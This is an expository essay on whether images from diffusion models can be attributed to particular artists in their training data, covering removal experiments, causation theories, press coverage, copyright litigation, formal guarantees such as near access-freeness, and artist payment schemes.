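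In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) changed the training data by making some concepts scarce or leaving them out of the captions. They found a sharp transition in whether the model could draw a concept, and only a small number of examples were needed to reach it. They tested this by adjusting the model's internal activity, which often still produced a concept when prompts no longer did. A painter's style could therefore remain in a model that no longer responds to the painter's name, and a test with prompts alone would miss it.

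A distinctive name or title can matter more than the number of images. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic found that recognition of famous still images correlated at 0.50 with the distinctiveness of their titles. The number of related training images had only a modest effect. *The Kiss* and *Wish You Were Here* appear often in the data, but their titles almost never produced the famous images, probably because many unrelated captions contain the same words. Replacing one word of a title also weakened recognition, as when "The Scream" became "The Shriek".

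### Fine-tuning on a few works

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new images. It changes the outputs by design, so the images in that set can matter far more than they would among a billion others. A common method, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

The rank is the width of B and the height of A. With a rank of 1, adapting a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix takes only 2,000 new numbers.

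In *Opt-In Art* (2024), Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether a model needs to have seen art before it can learn a style this way. They trained a text-to-image model from scratch on about 9 million photographs, after removing images with art-related captions or content. In a sample of 10,000 remaining images, 71 contained some artwork, mostly sculptures and logos, but none contained a painting. They also replaced CLIP with a text encoder that had never been trained on images.

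They then fine-tuned the model separately for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist (about 22 on average). 76.2% of participants preferred its imitations to those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name alone. For a fairer comparison, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in the same way, and participants rated the two about equally. So for these artists, earlier exposure to art gave little advantage once the model had a few examples.

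Art in the original training data still helped with some methods. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference image without fine-tuning, scored 0.47 on CSD with Stable Diffusion but 0.22 with the photograph-only model. In a direct comparison, participants chose the fine-tuned photograph-only model over StyleAligned with Stable Diffusion 31.5% of the time. Other artists might need more examples, because the 17 artists had distinctive styles and Ren and colleagues selected consistent works by each.

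With permission, they repeated the experiment with 11 works by the living artist Alan Kenny. He found the compositions weak but recognised his style, saying "I see me in them, yes, very strongly".

Repetition probably explains most of the difference between the 22 paintings here and the thresholds of 112 to 241. Fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps of five images each, so the model saw each painting about 230 times on average. The number of works needed for a style therefore depends on how much of the training is spent on them. Even the smallest add-on was enough. In a test that restyled existing images, an add-on of rank 1 scored 0.29 on CSD and one of rank 64 scored 0.21.

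With so few images, a single work could matter. Under the linear account, a pattern found in only one of 11 training images would appear at about 30% of its original strength, compared with 1% if it were in one of 10,000. Fine-tuning isn't linear, so this is only a rough guide. Ren and colleagues did not test it by leaving out individual paintings.

The choice of images also affects the pictures when a prompt asks for the new subject together with something else. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of images with more or less visual variety, then prompted it for both. Subjects learned from very similar images were more likely to crowd out the other thing in the prompt.

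A newer method needs no fine-tuning for each style. *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward* (2026) trains a separate network to predict a LoRA add-on from a few reference images, and tests it with recent generators including FLUX.2 and HiDream-O1. Because the style comes from works the user supplies with the request, removing the artist from the generator's training set might change little.

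### Images altered on purpose

Deliberate changes can have much larger effects than random ones of the same size. Suppose 100 images each push the denoiser's output by the same small amount. Their combined effect is typically about 10 times one push if the directions are random and independent, but 100 times if they all point the same way. Experiments that remove images at random therefore can't show how large an effect a deliberate change could have.

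Altering a small number of images can shift a model's outputs for a chosen concept, at least in fine-tuning. Some artists slightly alter their works before publication so that a model fine-tuned on them fails to learn the style. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) compares a uniform alteration with one tailored to each work. Of the 20% of works that were hardest to protect, 43% met the study's protection threshold with the uniform method and 96% with the tailored one.

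This result depends on the CSD score, so it may be less reliable for artists whom the score can't distinguish from others. It also concerns fine-tuning, where the altered works can make up the whole training set. In a set of a billion images, the same few works would be a tiny share of the data but could still be a large share of the images with one artist's name.

### Predicting a large change

Before retraining, an experimenter can roughly estimate how sensitive a picture is to a removal by counting the training images that fit the prompt and how many of them would remain. The remaining images include near-duplicates and images under other spellings of a name. Removing one painter's work might leave many thousands of suitable images for "a landscape at dusk" but none for a landscape "in the style of" that painter.

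The intermediate cases are harder to predict. If 200 of the 300 images that fit a prompt are removed, the size of the change depends on whether the model can learn the same thing from the other 100. Someone who wants to cause a large change can look for prompts with few relevant images and no good substitutes, so a deliberate removal can have a large effect even if random removals have a small effect on average.

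## If a picture survives an artist's removal, did the artist help cause it?

An artist can help cause a picture even if it would have looked the same without that artist's work, because other works in the training set can stand in for the missing ones. Dai and Gifford suspect that this redundancy is why single removals have so little effect in large training sets. Removing one artist at a time shows whether a picture depends on that artist alone, but it can't distinguish an artist who has good substitutes from one who contributed nothing.

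### The but-for argument

The reasoning of Dai and Gifford comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A work is responsible for a picture only if the picture would have been different without it.
2. If a model has trained on enough images, many of its pictures would have been the same without any one work.
3. So no single work is responsible for those pictures.

The same argument applies to all the works of one artist. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The evidence that pictures survive such removals is good for generic pictures but thin for prompts that name an artist. The philosophical dispute is about the but-for test, under which a work is a cause of a picture only if removing that work alone would have changed the picture.

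Dai and Gifford support the test by citing *Causation*, a 1973 article by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis says one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. He held that dependence is enough for causation but not necessary. He also counted an event as a cause if a chain of dependence connects it to the effect, even when the effect doesn't depend on it directly.

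The chains are meant to handle backup causes. Suppose a gunman shoots someone, and a second gunman would have fired if the first had not. The victim would have died anyway, so the death doesn't depend on the first gunman's decision to shoot. But it does depend on his bullet once it is in the air, because by then the second gunman has put down his weapon. The bullet depends on the decision, so the first gunman caused the death.

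This doesn't directly help an artist who has substitutes. Removing the artist's works would change the network's weights, but slightly different weights would produce the same picture. The picture therefore doesn't depend on the exact weights, and the chain breaks at that step. Lewis also set aside cases where several causes have an equal claim, saying he had no firm opinions about them. His article supports calling a work a cause when its removal changes the picture, but gives little support for denying that a work is a cause when its removal leaves the picture the same.

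### More causes than the picture needs

An effect is overdetermined if its causes were more than enough to produce it. The classic example is a victim hit by two bullets at once, each of which would have been fatal. By the but-for test, neither shot caused the death, which is hard to accept because the victim would have lived if neither had been fired. Similarly, when a committee passes a motion by eleven votes to none and six would have been enough, the motion passes because of the votes, even though no single vote made a difference.

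Training sets could work the same way. Suppose artists A, B and C paint in one style, and a model learns that style if its training set includes at least two of them. A fourth artist, D, paints something unrelated. A model trained on all four draws a picture in the shared style. It would still have learned that style if its training set had left out any one of A, B or C, but not if it had left out two of them.

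The but-for test gives the same result for A and D because removing either one alone changes nothing. But removing A and B together changes the picture, while removing D and B together does not. Training models on random subsets of the artists would also show the difference. If an experimenter includes each artist with a probability of one half, the style appears in 75% of the models trained on A's work and 25% of those trained without it, while for D the figure is 50% in both cases.

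So the picture isn't causally independent of A, although Dai and Gifford describe a picture with a small counterfactual radius as causally independent of any single unit. Their false attribution rate can likewise count an attribution to A as false, even though A is one of the three artists from whom the model learned the style.

Testing groups of artists takes far more work than testing them one at a time. One of Dai and Gifford's models trained on works by 744 artists, who form 276,396 pairs and about 68 million groups of three. Dai and Gifford's ensembles are also poorly suited to removing pairs. In the earlier six-member example, removing the units with the code words 111000 and 000111 would switch off every member.

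Random subsets take less work, but they have to be the right size. Suppose 1,000 artists, including A, share a style, and any 20 of them are enough for a model to learn it. A random half of the data would contain hundreds of them, so the style would appear with or without A. If the experimenter kept each artist with a probability of 2%, including A would raise the chance that the style appears by about nine percentage points. But a model trained on 2% of the data may be a poor guide to the full model.

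### Tests built for overdetermination

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test in the 1980s, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. A and B together are sufficient for the style, but B alone is not, so A is a necessary element of that set and therefore a cause. B and C are also causes. D is not, because any sufficient set that includes D remains sufficient without it.

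The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same verdict with a model made of variables and equations. Each artist has a variable, which is 1 if the training set includes the artist's work and 0 if it doesn't, and the style appears if

A + B + C ≥ 2

Under their 2005 definition, roughly, A is a cause if some change to the other variables makes the style depend on A and leaves the style in place as long as A is present. Setting C to 0 meets this condition. The style then appears if A is present, because A and B make two, and disappears if A is absent.

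Halpern revised the definition in 2015 to allow other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. A alone no longer qualifies as a cause, because B and C were both present. A and B together do, because removing both eliminates the style and removing only one doesn't. A is therefore part of a cause, which Halpern suggests is often what people mean by "a cause". On this definition, Dai and Gifford are right that no single artist is the cause of the picture, but that doesn't mean A played no part.

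All of these tests also need a rule for when two pictures count as different. Dai and Gifford write that, strictly, a picture is unattributable only if every counterfactual is identical to it, but in practice they accept similar pictures. If any changed pixel counts as a difference, nearly every artist passes the but-for test, because removing almost any work will change the picture. If only noticeable changes count, nearly every artist may fail it, even though removing them one after another could turn the picture into a completely different one.

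### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit for a result among the people who produced it. To calculate it, we imagine adding the artists to the training set one at a time, in every possible order, and in each order we credit the artist whose arrival makes the style appear. In the example, that is always the second of the three. The orders ABC and CBA credit B, BAC and CAB credit A, and ACB and BCA credit C. Each artist gets the credit in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Including D doesn't change these values, because D never makes the style appear and so has a value of zero.

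For n artists, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include artist i, |S| is the number of artists in the group, and v(S) is 1 if a model trained on that group draws the style and 0 otherwise. The values add up to 1 as long as the full group produces the style and an empty one does not. The effects of removing A, B and C one at a time add up to zero.

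However, a Shapley value doesn't show whether the picture would have changed without the artist. The table compares it with the degree of responsibility that Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004. An artist's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other artists an experimenter must remove before the picture depends on that artist.

| Artists needed for the style | Removing one changes the picture | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
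|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | No | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Any two of the three | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| All three | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |

All three artists are causes under the NESS test in every row. Each artist's Shapley value, or share of the credit, stays at 1/3 however many of them the model needs, because the artists are interchangeable. Dividing the credit and determining whether the picture depended on A therefore require different numbers.

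### Are groups and tiny shares enough?

Dai and Gifford can accept much of this, because they limit their claim to single units and write that their findings don't rule out attributing a picture to a group. Dai also accepts that the works matter together, saying that the model would obviously not exist if someone took out every artwork (Yavuz, 2026, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*).

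*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) counts a collection of images as influential if a model retrained from scratch without it can no longer generate the picture. In the example, A and B form such a collection, but so do A, B and D, although D contributed nothing, and so does the whole training set. This definition needs an extra condition, like Halpern's, that removing a smaller part of the collection would not have the same effect.

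A defender of the but-for argument could also reply that a share can be positive and still too small to explain anything. If n artists are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of 1/n, which is less than 0.05% for the 2,108 artists in ArtBench. An explanation should help us understand why the model drew this picture and not another. Naming an artist who has the same tiny share in every picture doesn't help with that, just as oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the house next door did not.

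This is a good reason not to name one artist as the source of a generic picture. But a small contribution still counts, and artists' contributions are not always small or equal. In *Diffusing the Creator*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2023) contrast Jimmy, who posts 27 ordinary photographs of his cat, with Jamal, a digital artist who spent years developing a distinctive style. Jimmy's photographs make no recognisable difference to generated pictures of cats. But they expect that a model retrained without Jamal's works could no longer reproduce his style, and that if his palette had been warmer, generated pictures in his style would be warmer too. This is a thought experiment, and they did not retrain a model, but it is consistent with the evidence that an artist's works matter more when the prompt asks for that artist.

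Khosrowi and colleagues also use a removal test, judging how relevant or redundant a contribution was by considering what the output would have looked like without it. But they treat the answer as a matter of degree and as one consideration among several, including originality, effort, control over the result and how directly someone contributed. No single consideration is necessary for credit. Someone who hands a painter her brushes is easy to replace, but may still deserve some credit after doing so for hundreds of hours. By the same reasoning, an artist could have a claim to credit for a picture that would have survived without their work.

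The claim would usually be weak, because the artist's work affects the picture only through the model. Khosrowi and colleagues call even Jamal only a distant co-creator. Their account is also about credit, which depends partly on value judgements. Someone can earn credit for effort that makes no difference to the result, so the account doesn't settle what caused the picture.

### Imitations, parodies and reproductions

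Removing an artist's works from a training set doesn't remove the artist's influence on other people's works. Yavuz asked Dai what would happen if all of David Hockney's paintings were missing, including *A Bigger Splash*, his 1967 picture of a swimming pool. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said a model might still produce something like the painting if the data contained traces of it. Yavuz mentioned parodies, glimpses and echoes as possible traces.

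Imitations can make an important artist look dispensable. Suppose a model can learn a style from the original artist's works alone, or from those of two imitators together, but not from one imitator. If it trains on all three, removing any one of them doesn't change the picture, so the original artist fails the but-for test. Yet Shapley values give the original artist 2/3 of the credit and each imitator 1/6.

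Even 2/3 may be too low, because the calculation covers only the works in the training set and ignores who learned from whom. If one artist paints an original, another copies it exactly, and either work alone is enough for the model to produce the picture, each artist gets a Shapley value of 1/2, though most people would say the picture's look came from the first artist.

"Without the artist" can mean that the artist's files were missing from the training set, or that the artist never made the works. Dai and Gifford test the effect of missing files. If Hockney had never painted *A Bigger Splash*, there would be no photographs or parodies of it either. The painting could therefore pass the but-for test as a cause of a recognisable version, even if no single file does.

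Lewis's chains also work better here than for the network's weights. Suppose the training data contain no Hockneys, and the model learned the composition from parodies. The picture depends on the parodies, and the parodies depend on Hockney, so Hockney is a cause of the picture.

### Removing the influence as well

An experiment on indirect influence would have to remove derived works along with the originals, so the experimenter would first have to decide what counts as derived. Reproductions, crops and photographs of a painting on a museum wall are fairly easy cases. Parodies and deliberate imitations are harder, and there is no obvious cutoff among later painters whom the artist influenced only slightly.

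Finding these works would also be difficult. A caption search would miss works whose captions don't name the artist, and a style search would return other works from the same tradition. Dates would help, since a painting from 1920 can't derive from one made in 1967, but a file's date often isn't the date of the work it shows. To estimate how much the search misses, the experimenter could hide some known imitations in the collection and count how many the search finds. The text encoder and the autoencoder would need retraining too.

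The experiment should then compare four training sets:

- the full collection
- the collection without the originals
- the collection without the derived works
- the collection without either

If the picture changes only when both the originals and the derived works are removed, each can substitute for the other. The experimenter would need to train several models on each training set and use the same sampling noise and prompts throughout. Some prompts should name the artist and others should only describe the style. In separate control runs, the experimenter should instead remove an equal number of works of similar date and subject that have no link to the artist, because deleting thousands of modern paintings could change the pictures regardless of who painted them.

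Even this wouldn't recreate a world without the artist, because the imitators would have painted something else, and those paintings might be in the training set. An invented style would allow a cleaner test. The experimenter could commission original works in it, have other artists imitate and parody them, and add everything to a large training set. The experimenter would then have a full list of the derived works. The results might not carry over to an artist whose influence has spread for decades, but they would show how many imitations it takes to replace the originals.

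### How the press reported the study

Dai and Gifford write in their title that outputs are "often" unattributable. In their discussion they go further and call attribution, by which they mean finding one responsible unit, "practically impossible" for current diffusion models.

Many readers will have seen only the stronger claim. The headline of Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* goes on to call this impossible, citing a new study. The article adds that removing an artist's work leaves the picture the same, even if the picture looks exactly like that work. The study doesn't show this, and its authors accept that near-copies of training images are an exception. Olivier (2026), in *IA générative*, used "impossible" in the headline and the French for "practically impossible" in the summary. The headline of Europa Press' *Un hallazgo del MIT revela que ninguna obra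 o autor influye* (2026) is closer to the paper because it says that no work or author influences the picture "por sí solo" (by itself), but it omits "often".

Some of the strong wording came from the researchers and their university. MIT's announcement said the connection between a picture and its sources "has disappeared", and quoted Dai as saying that if removing data leaves the output unchanged, "that piece of data didn't affect the output". The example of the three artists shows that data can affect an output even when removing it changes nothing. Schmidt Futures, co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supported the work.

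Several outlets also reported a result about style that the study didn't test. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) says a picture might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed. MIT News summarises a *Fast Company* article in similar terms in *Does generative AI actually copy artists?*, and does the same for *The Register*. It also quotes *Computerworld* as saying that a model could reproduce even the removed image. Dai and Gifford never asked a model for a named artist's style, and a picture that survives an artist's removal may never have been in that style, though imitators might well preserve a style like Picasso's.

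Yavuz, a visual artist and the artistic director of the Contemporary Istanbul Foundation, is sceptical of both sides. He compares an artist who objects to every generated image with someone who accuses a stranger on a beach of building a sandcastle with their sand. But he admits the comparison is flawed, because a model can pick out particular grains if a user asks for them. He argues that the findings don't excuse the way companies trained their models.

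The most detailed criticism comes from Paul Melcher in Kaptur. Melcher has worked in image licensing and related technology for more than 20 years, including as an executive at the photo agencies Corbis and Gamma Press, and writes for people who license images for a living. He objects to an example in the press coverage in which a model draws the *Mona Lisa* without having trained on it. He notes that the example isn't in the paper and that a model can't draw a specific painting it has no information about. Removing a file from the training data doesn't remove the work, because reproductions, crops and descriptions of it remain.

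Melcher is right about this, and his point also applies to the *Computerworld* example. But he accepts the but-for test when he writes in Kaptur that, for models trained on tens of thousands of images, the closest match is almost never the actual cause. The closest match could be one of several sufficient causes. He also concludes that a trained model contains no information about which images produced an output, so companies must keep records before training. Good records would help, and would also benefit people who sell licences. But attribution scores computed from finished models can identify groups of images whose removal changes a picture, so some of that information remains.

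## What follows for copyright claims and payments to artists?

Attribution decay has little effect on the claim that a company infringed copyright by copying an artist's works for training, because that claim doesn't depend on what the model later draws. It matters more when an artist objects to a particular picture, but it helps the company least when the picture closely resembles the artist's work. It also makes paying artists picture by picture hard, unless the company keeps each artist's contribution separate from the start.

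### Two different claims

To train an image generator, a company first copies many images onto its own computers. US copyright law gives owners the exclusive right to copy their works, so an artist can object to this copying even if removing their work from the training data would leave every picture the model draws unchanged.

The company's main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. One factor courts weigh is the effect on the market for the original work, which can depend on the model's outputs. In 2025, two federal courts held that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. As the law firm Fenwick explains, they disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated text that doesn't itself infringe counts as market harm. The court in the Anthropic case refused to count it, while the court in the Meta case was willing to but found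 that the authors had not shown any such harm.

On the Meta court's view, an illustrator could complain that a generator floods the market with cheap illustrations, even if none of them looks like the illustrator's own. The company could cite attribution decay and reply that its generator would compete just as well without that illustrator's work. But it could say the same to every illustrator, even though a model trained on no illustrations at all might hardly compete with them.

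An artist can also claim that a particular picture infringes. That claim does depend on where the picture came from, so a removal experiment could in principle be evidence.

### Does a surviving picture refute access?

To win a US copyright claim over a picture, an artist has to show that the picture resulted from copying their work and is substantially similar to the parts of that work that copyright protects. Copyright protects a particular expression of an idea, but not the idea itself or a general style.

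Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts let plaintiffs prove it indirectly by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities would be unlikely without copying. A defendant who arrived at the same result without copying, which lawyers call independent creation, has not infringed. In *Sheldon v. MGM* (1936), Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but somehow composed it anew would be an author. Copying doesn't have to be deliberate, though. In 1976 a federal court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord".

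Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". They worry that a company that collected enough protected works could then sell substitutes for them without infringing.

This is probably wrong as a statement about access. In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), the federal appeals court that covers California treated access as a reasonable opportunity to see or copy the work. Inclusion in a training set should easily meet that test, since the company's software processed the file. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the same court observed that access means less now that so many works are online, but a work's inclusion in a training set is much more specific evidence of access than its availability on the internet.

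The remark makes more sense as an argument about copying. Access matters because it makes copying a more likely explanation for a similarity. If a model trained without the work draws the same picture, the similarity may have another explanation, such as a common subject or a convention that many artists follow. The company could offer that picture as evidence of independent creation.

The artist could reply that independent creation depends on how the picture was actually made, and the model that drew it did train on the work. A student who copies an answer has copied it even if she would have worked it out herself. The artist could also point to copies of the work in the remaining data, since copying from a copy still counts as copying. A model that learned a painting from posters of it has not created it independently. A removal experiment therefore helps the company only if the experimenter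 also removed reproductions and close imitations.

The argument from attribution decay may rarely decide a case. The evidence for it is best for generic pictures, but these are usually not substantially similar to any one work, so a claim about them would fail anyway. The artist's claim is strongest for near-copies, which Dai and Gifford accept as exceptions to attribution decay. That leaves pictures that closely resemble a work but that the model would still produce if the work were removed from the training set. This could happen because the work is conventional, which helps the company, or because the training set contains other copies of it, which helps the artist.

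James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, and that courts will need other methods if attribution fails. They could, for example, look for arbitrary details that were reproduced. Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to their maps because a rival whose map includes them almost certainly copied them. A distorted signature in a generated picture would be similar evidence.

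As a safeguard, Dai and Gifford also propose generating pictures until one has a small enough counterfactual radius and releasing only that one. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such methods to claim that their outputs are not derivative of anyone's work. But a small radius doesn't rule out a copy. If twenty websites each supply a photograph of the same painting, and each photograph counts as a separate unit, an exact copy of the painting could pass the test. The company would also have to check for resemblance.

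### Where the image cases stand

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which began in January 2023, eight artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway on behalf of a proposed class. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed several of the artists' copyright theories to proceed, including one that distributing a model amounts to distributing their works. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, he noted that these theories depend on whether the models contain the works in some form, and left that question for summary judgment.

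Whether a model contains a work and whether a picture depends on that work are separate questions. A model could have memorised an image that it never reproduces from ordinary prompts, and it could generate a picture that depends on works it doesn't store.

The parties are due to exchange opening expert reports on 8 December 2026. The hearing on class certification and summary judgment is on 29 September 2027, and there is no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

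The parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) suggests that a removal experiment would be difficult to organise. The artists reported trouble finding a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify. They also said that Stability AI had handed over about 100 terabytes of training data, in more than 260,000 files, with no index. Stability AI replied that it keeps the data in this form and disputed that the artists' existing requests covered a guide to the data. Anyone retraining a model without one artist's work would first have to know which files the model was trained on.

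The artists also accuse Midjourney of imitating their distinctive styles. Copyright doesn't generally protect style, so they rely on trade dress, a branch of trademark law concerned with whether customers associate a particular look with its source. A removal experiment would not show whether customers make that association.

EVOX Productions, a car photography company, sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in July 2026 over about 104,000 photographs. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability AI argues that training on the photographs was fair use and that EVOX sued too late. It also argues that users generate the outputs, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", such as white backgrounds and a certain camera height. Runway and DeviantArt make similar arguments, and both deny training the model. The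 hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

The EVOX photographs are a tiny share of the billions of images in the LAION datasets, but they could be a large share of the ones showing a car against a white background. Removing all of them might change the pictures a model generates of that kind. Even then, EVOX would have to show that the generated pictures contain protected expression and not just a look.

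Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI during their UK trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It also abandoned its claim about outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported or dealt in.

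In November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it doesn't store or reproduce the works. The judge did accept that an intangible article can be an infringing copy, as Wilkins (2025) explains. She gave Getty permission to appeal and had the order state that the court had not decided the abandoned claims, according to Mondaq. Getty was due to argue its appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A court could decide differently about a model that has memorised works. A week after the High Court's judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models contained song lyrics they had memorised.

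Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are also suing Midjourney over pictures of their characters. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI. If a model trained without a studio's own images could still draw one of its characters, that would help Midjourney very little, because the model could have learned the character from fan art and advertisements that copy it.

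The main rulings in the Andersen and Getty cases were decided on points other than retraining or removal, but at least one defendant has used related evidence. In 2025 *Vanity Fair* reported that an expert witness for Meta, in the case about books, estimated that a single book changed the performance of Meta's language model by less than 0.06%, and considered this no different from noise. This applies the but-for argument to a model's test scores instead of to a particular output.

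### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, suggested limiting how far a model's outputs may depend on any protected work. Let p(y | c) be the probability that the model draws the picture y from the prompt c, and let s_u(y | c) be the same probability for a "safe" model trained without the work u. The model is k-near access-free for that prompt if, for every protected work u and every picture y,

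log₂( p(y | c) / s_u(y | c) ) ≤ k

The model is then at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to draw any given picture. Suppose the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of drawing something very close to the work. With k = 10, the real model's chance is at most about one in a billion. With k = 40, the limit is above 1, so it gives no protection.

Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. They split the data so that each protected work is in only one of two parts, train a model on each part, and call their output probabilities q₁ and q₂. The combined model uses

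p(y | c) = min( q₁(y | c), q₂(y | c) ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If u is in the first part, the second model is safe for u. Since p is never more than q₂/Z, the condition holds with k = log₂(1/Z). Z measures how much the two models' distributions overlap, so k = 1 if they overlap by half.

Models trained on disjoint splits often draw very similar pictures, but this doesn't guarantee a small k, because two distributions can barely overlap even when their pictures look the same. Suppose every colour value in a 256 × 256 picture varies independently with a normal distribution, and the two models' averages for each value differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Nobody would notice the difference, but k would be about 92. This example is extreme, because real pixels are not independent.

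Differential privacy is an older and stricter condition. It limits how much the probabilities of the trained weights can change when one unit is removed. For every set W of possible weights,

P( θ(D) ∈ W ) ≤ eᵇ · P( θ(D∖u) ∈ W )

and the same must hold with D and D∖u exchanged. A smaller b gives more protection. Because the data affect a picture only through the weights, the same limit applies to the pictures, averaged over training randomness. Differential privacy therefore implies a form of near access-freeness. The reverse is not true, because both of the models that Vyas and colleagues combine may have memorised protected works, and only the combined output has to meet the condition.

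The guarantee also depends on what counts as one unit of training data. If the unit is one image and b = 1, removing an artist with 24 images could change a probability by a factor of up to e²⁴, or about 26 billion. To protect the artist, the company would have to treat all 24 images as one unit. The usual way to provide such a guarantee is to add noise to the weight updates during training, which tends to make the pictures worse.

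Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a near access-free model can still let users obtain exact copies. For example, suppose a safe model answers each prompt in a series with a random black or white square, while the real model uses the colours to encode a protected file, one bit per prompt. Each of the real model's answers is only twice as likely as it would be from the safe model, so k = 1 for every prompt. But someone who enters all the prompts can reconstruct the file.

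Cohen's alternative protects users whose behavior would be unlikely to lead to copying if the model had not trained on the work. He proved that differential privacy provides this protection if the training data contain no further copies of the work under other names. Such copies are therefore a problem for formal guarantees as well as for removal experiments.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) object more broadly in *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?* that a limit on all influence is too strict in some ways, because copyright law allows people to learn from a work and reuse its ideas. A court could also find that the company had access to the work, however small k is, because the company trained on it.

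### How could artists be paid?

Copyright claims are one route to payment, and licensing is another. The choice of scheme can completely change who gets the money. In the earlier example, artists A, B and C share a style that a model can learn from any two of them, while D paints something unrelated. Suppose they supply 50, 30, 20 and 900 images, and the model draws a picture in the shared style that looks most like a work by A. If the company sets aside one dollar for the picture, the artists receive:

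| Basis of payment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each artist alone | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |
| Shapley value | 33¢ | 33¢ | 33¢ | 0¢ |
| Closest resemblance | 100¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |
| Number of images supplied | 5¢ | 3¢ | 2¢ | 90¢ |

Attribution scores are not in the table because the methods often disagree about which images matter, so who gets paid would depend on the method. A score can also be negative, when the model would have denoised the picture better without that training image, and it is unclear how a payment scheme should treat negative scores. As attribution decays, one artist's effect gets harder to distinguish from training randomness. The scores are better at finding groups of influential images, so they might be more useful for paying an organisation that represents many similar artists.

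Shapley values don't fall to zero when artists can replace one another. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed royalties based on these values. They calculate the value of a group of sources from how likely a model trained on that group is to produce the output. But the shares can be tiny. If a company charged four cents for a picture and split a tenth of that among 2,108 interchangeable artists, it would have to sell more than half a million pictures for each artist to earn a dollar.

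Shapley payments also reward duplication. If any one copy of a work would have been enough to produce a picture, someone who submitted nine copies of another artist's work under nine names could collect nine tenths of the money for that picture. The company would need to find duplicates and check who owns them before dividing the payment.

Resemblance is much easier to compute than influence, but it is a poor guide to which works a picture depended on, and the false attribution rate rises with the size of the training set. Paying artists by resemblance is more defensible if the payment is meant to compensate them for competition. A buyer who wants something that looks like an artist's work may choose the generated picture instead, whether or not that artist's work influenced it.

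If artists are paid from a pool, nobody has to trace individual pictures. The stock image company Shutterstock has a fund that pays contributors according to how much of their content is in the datasets it licenses. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle claims over pirated copies, and those payments didn't depend on any output either. A pool suits the training claim well because that claim is about copying works, not about what the model draws.

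Paying by the number of images rewards quantity, as D's 90 cents show. An alternative is to pay for each contributor's effect on the whole model. Murata and colleagues describe a method by Lin and colleagues (2025) that uses Shapley values to credit contributors for properties such as image quality or diversity. It fine-tunes a smaller version of the model on the data from each group of contributors, which avoids retraining for every group. One contributor's effect on quality may also become very small in a large dataset, but the calculation doesn't have to be repeated for every picture.

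Another option is to pay for works that the user supplies with the request. Morreale and colleagues (2025) take this approach for music in *Attribution-by-design* because they consider attribution to training data intractable. The company then knows which works the user chose, but the artists whose works trained the model receive nothing from these payments.

### Keeping each artist's contribution separate

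If a company wants to know what each artist contributed, it can design the model so that it never mixes their works. Murata and colleagues, most of whom work at Sony, developed a method of this kind in November 2026. They keep a base model θ₀ fixed and train one small add-on Δθ_g for each source g, using only that source's images. When a user enters a prompt, the model uses the weights

θ = θ₀ + w₁Δθ₁ + w₂Δθ₂ + …

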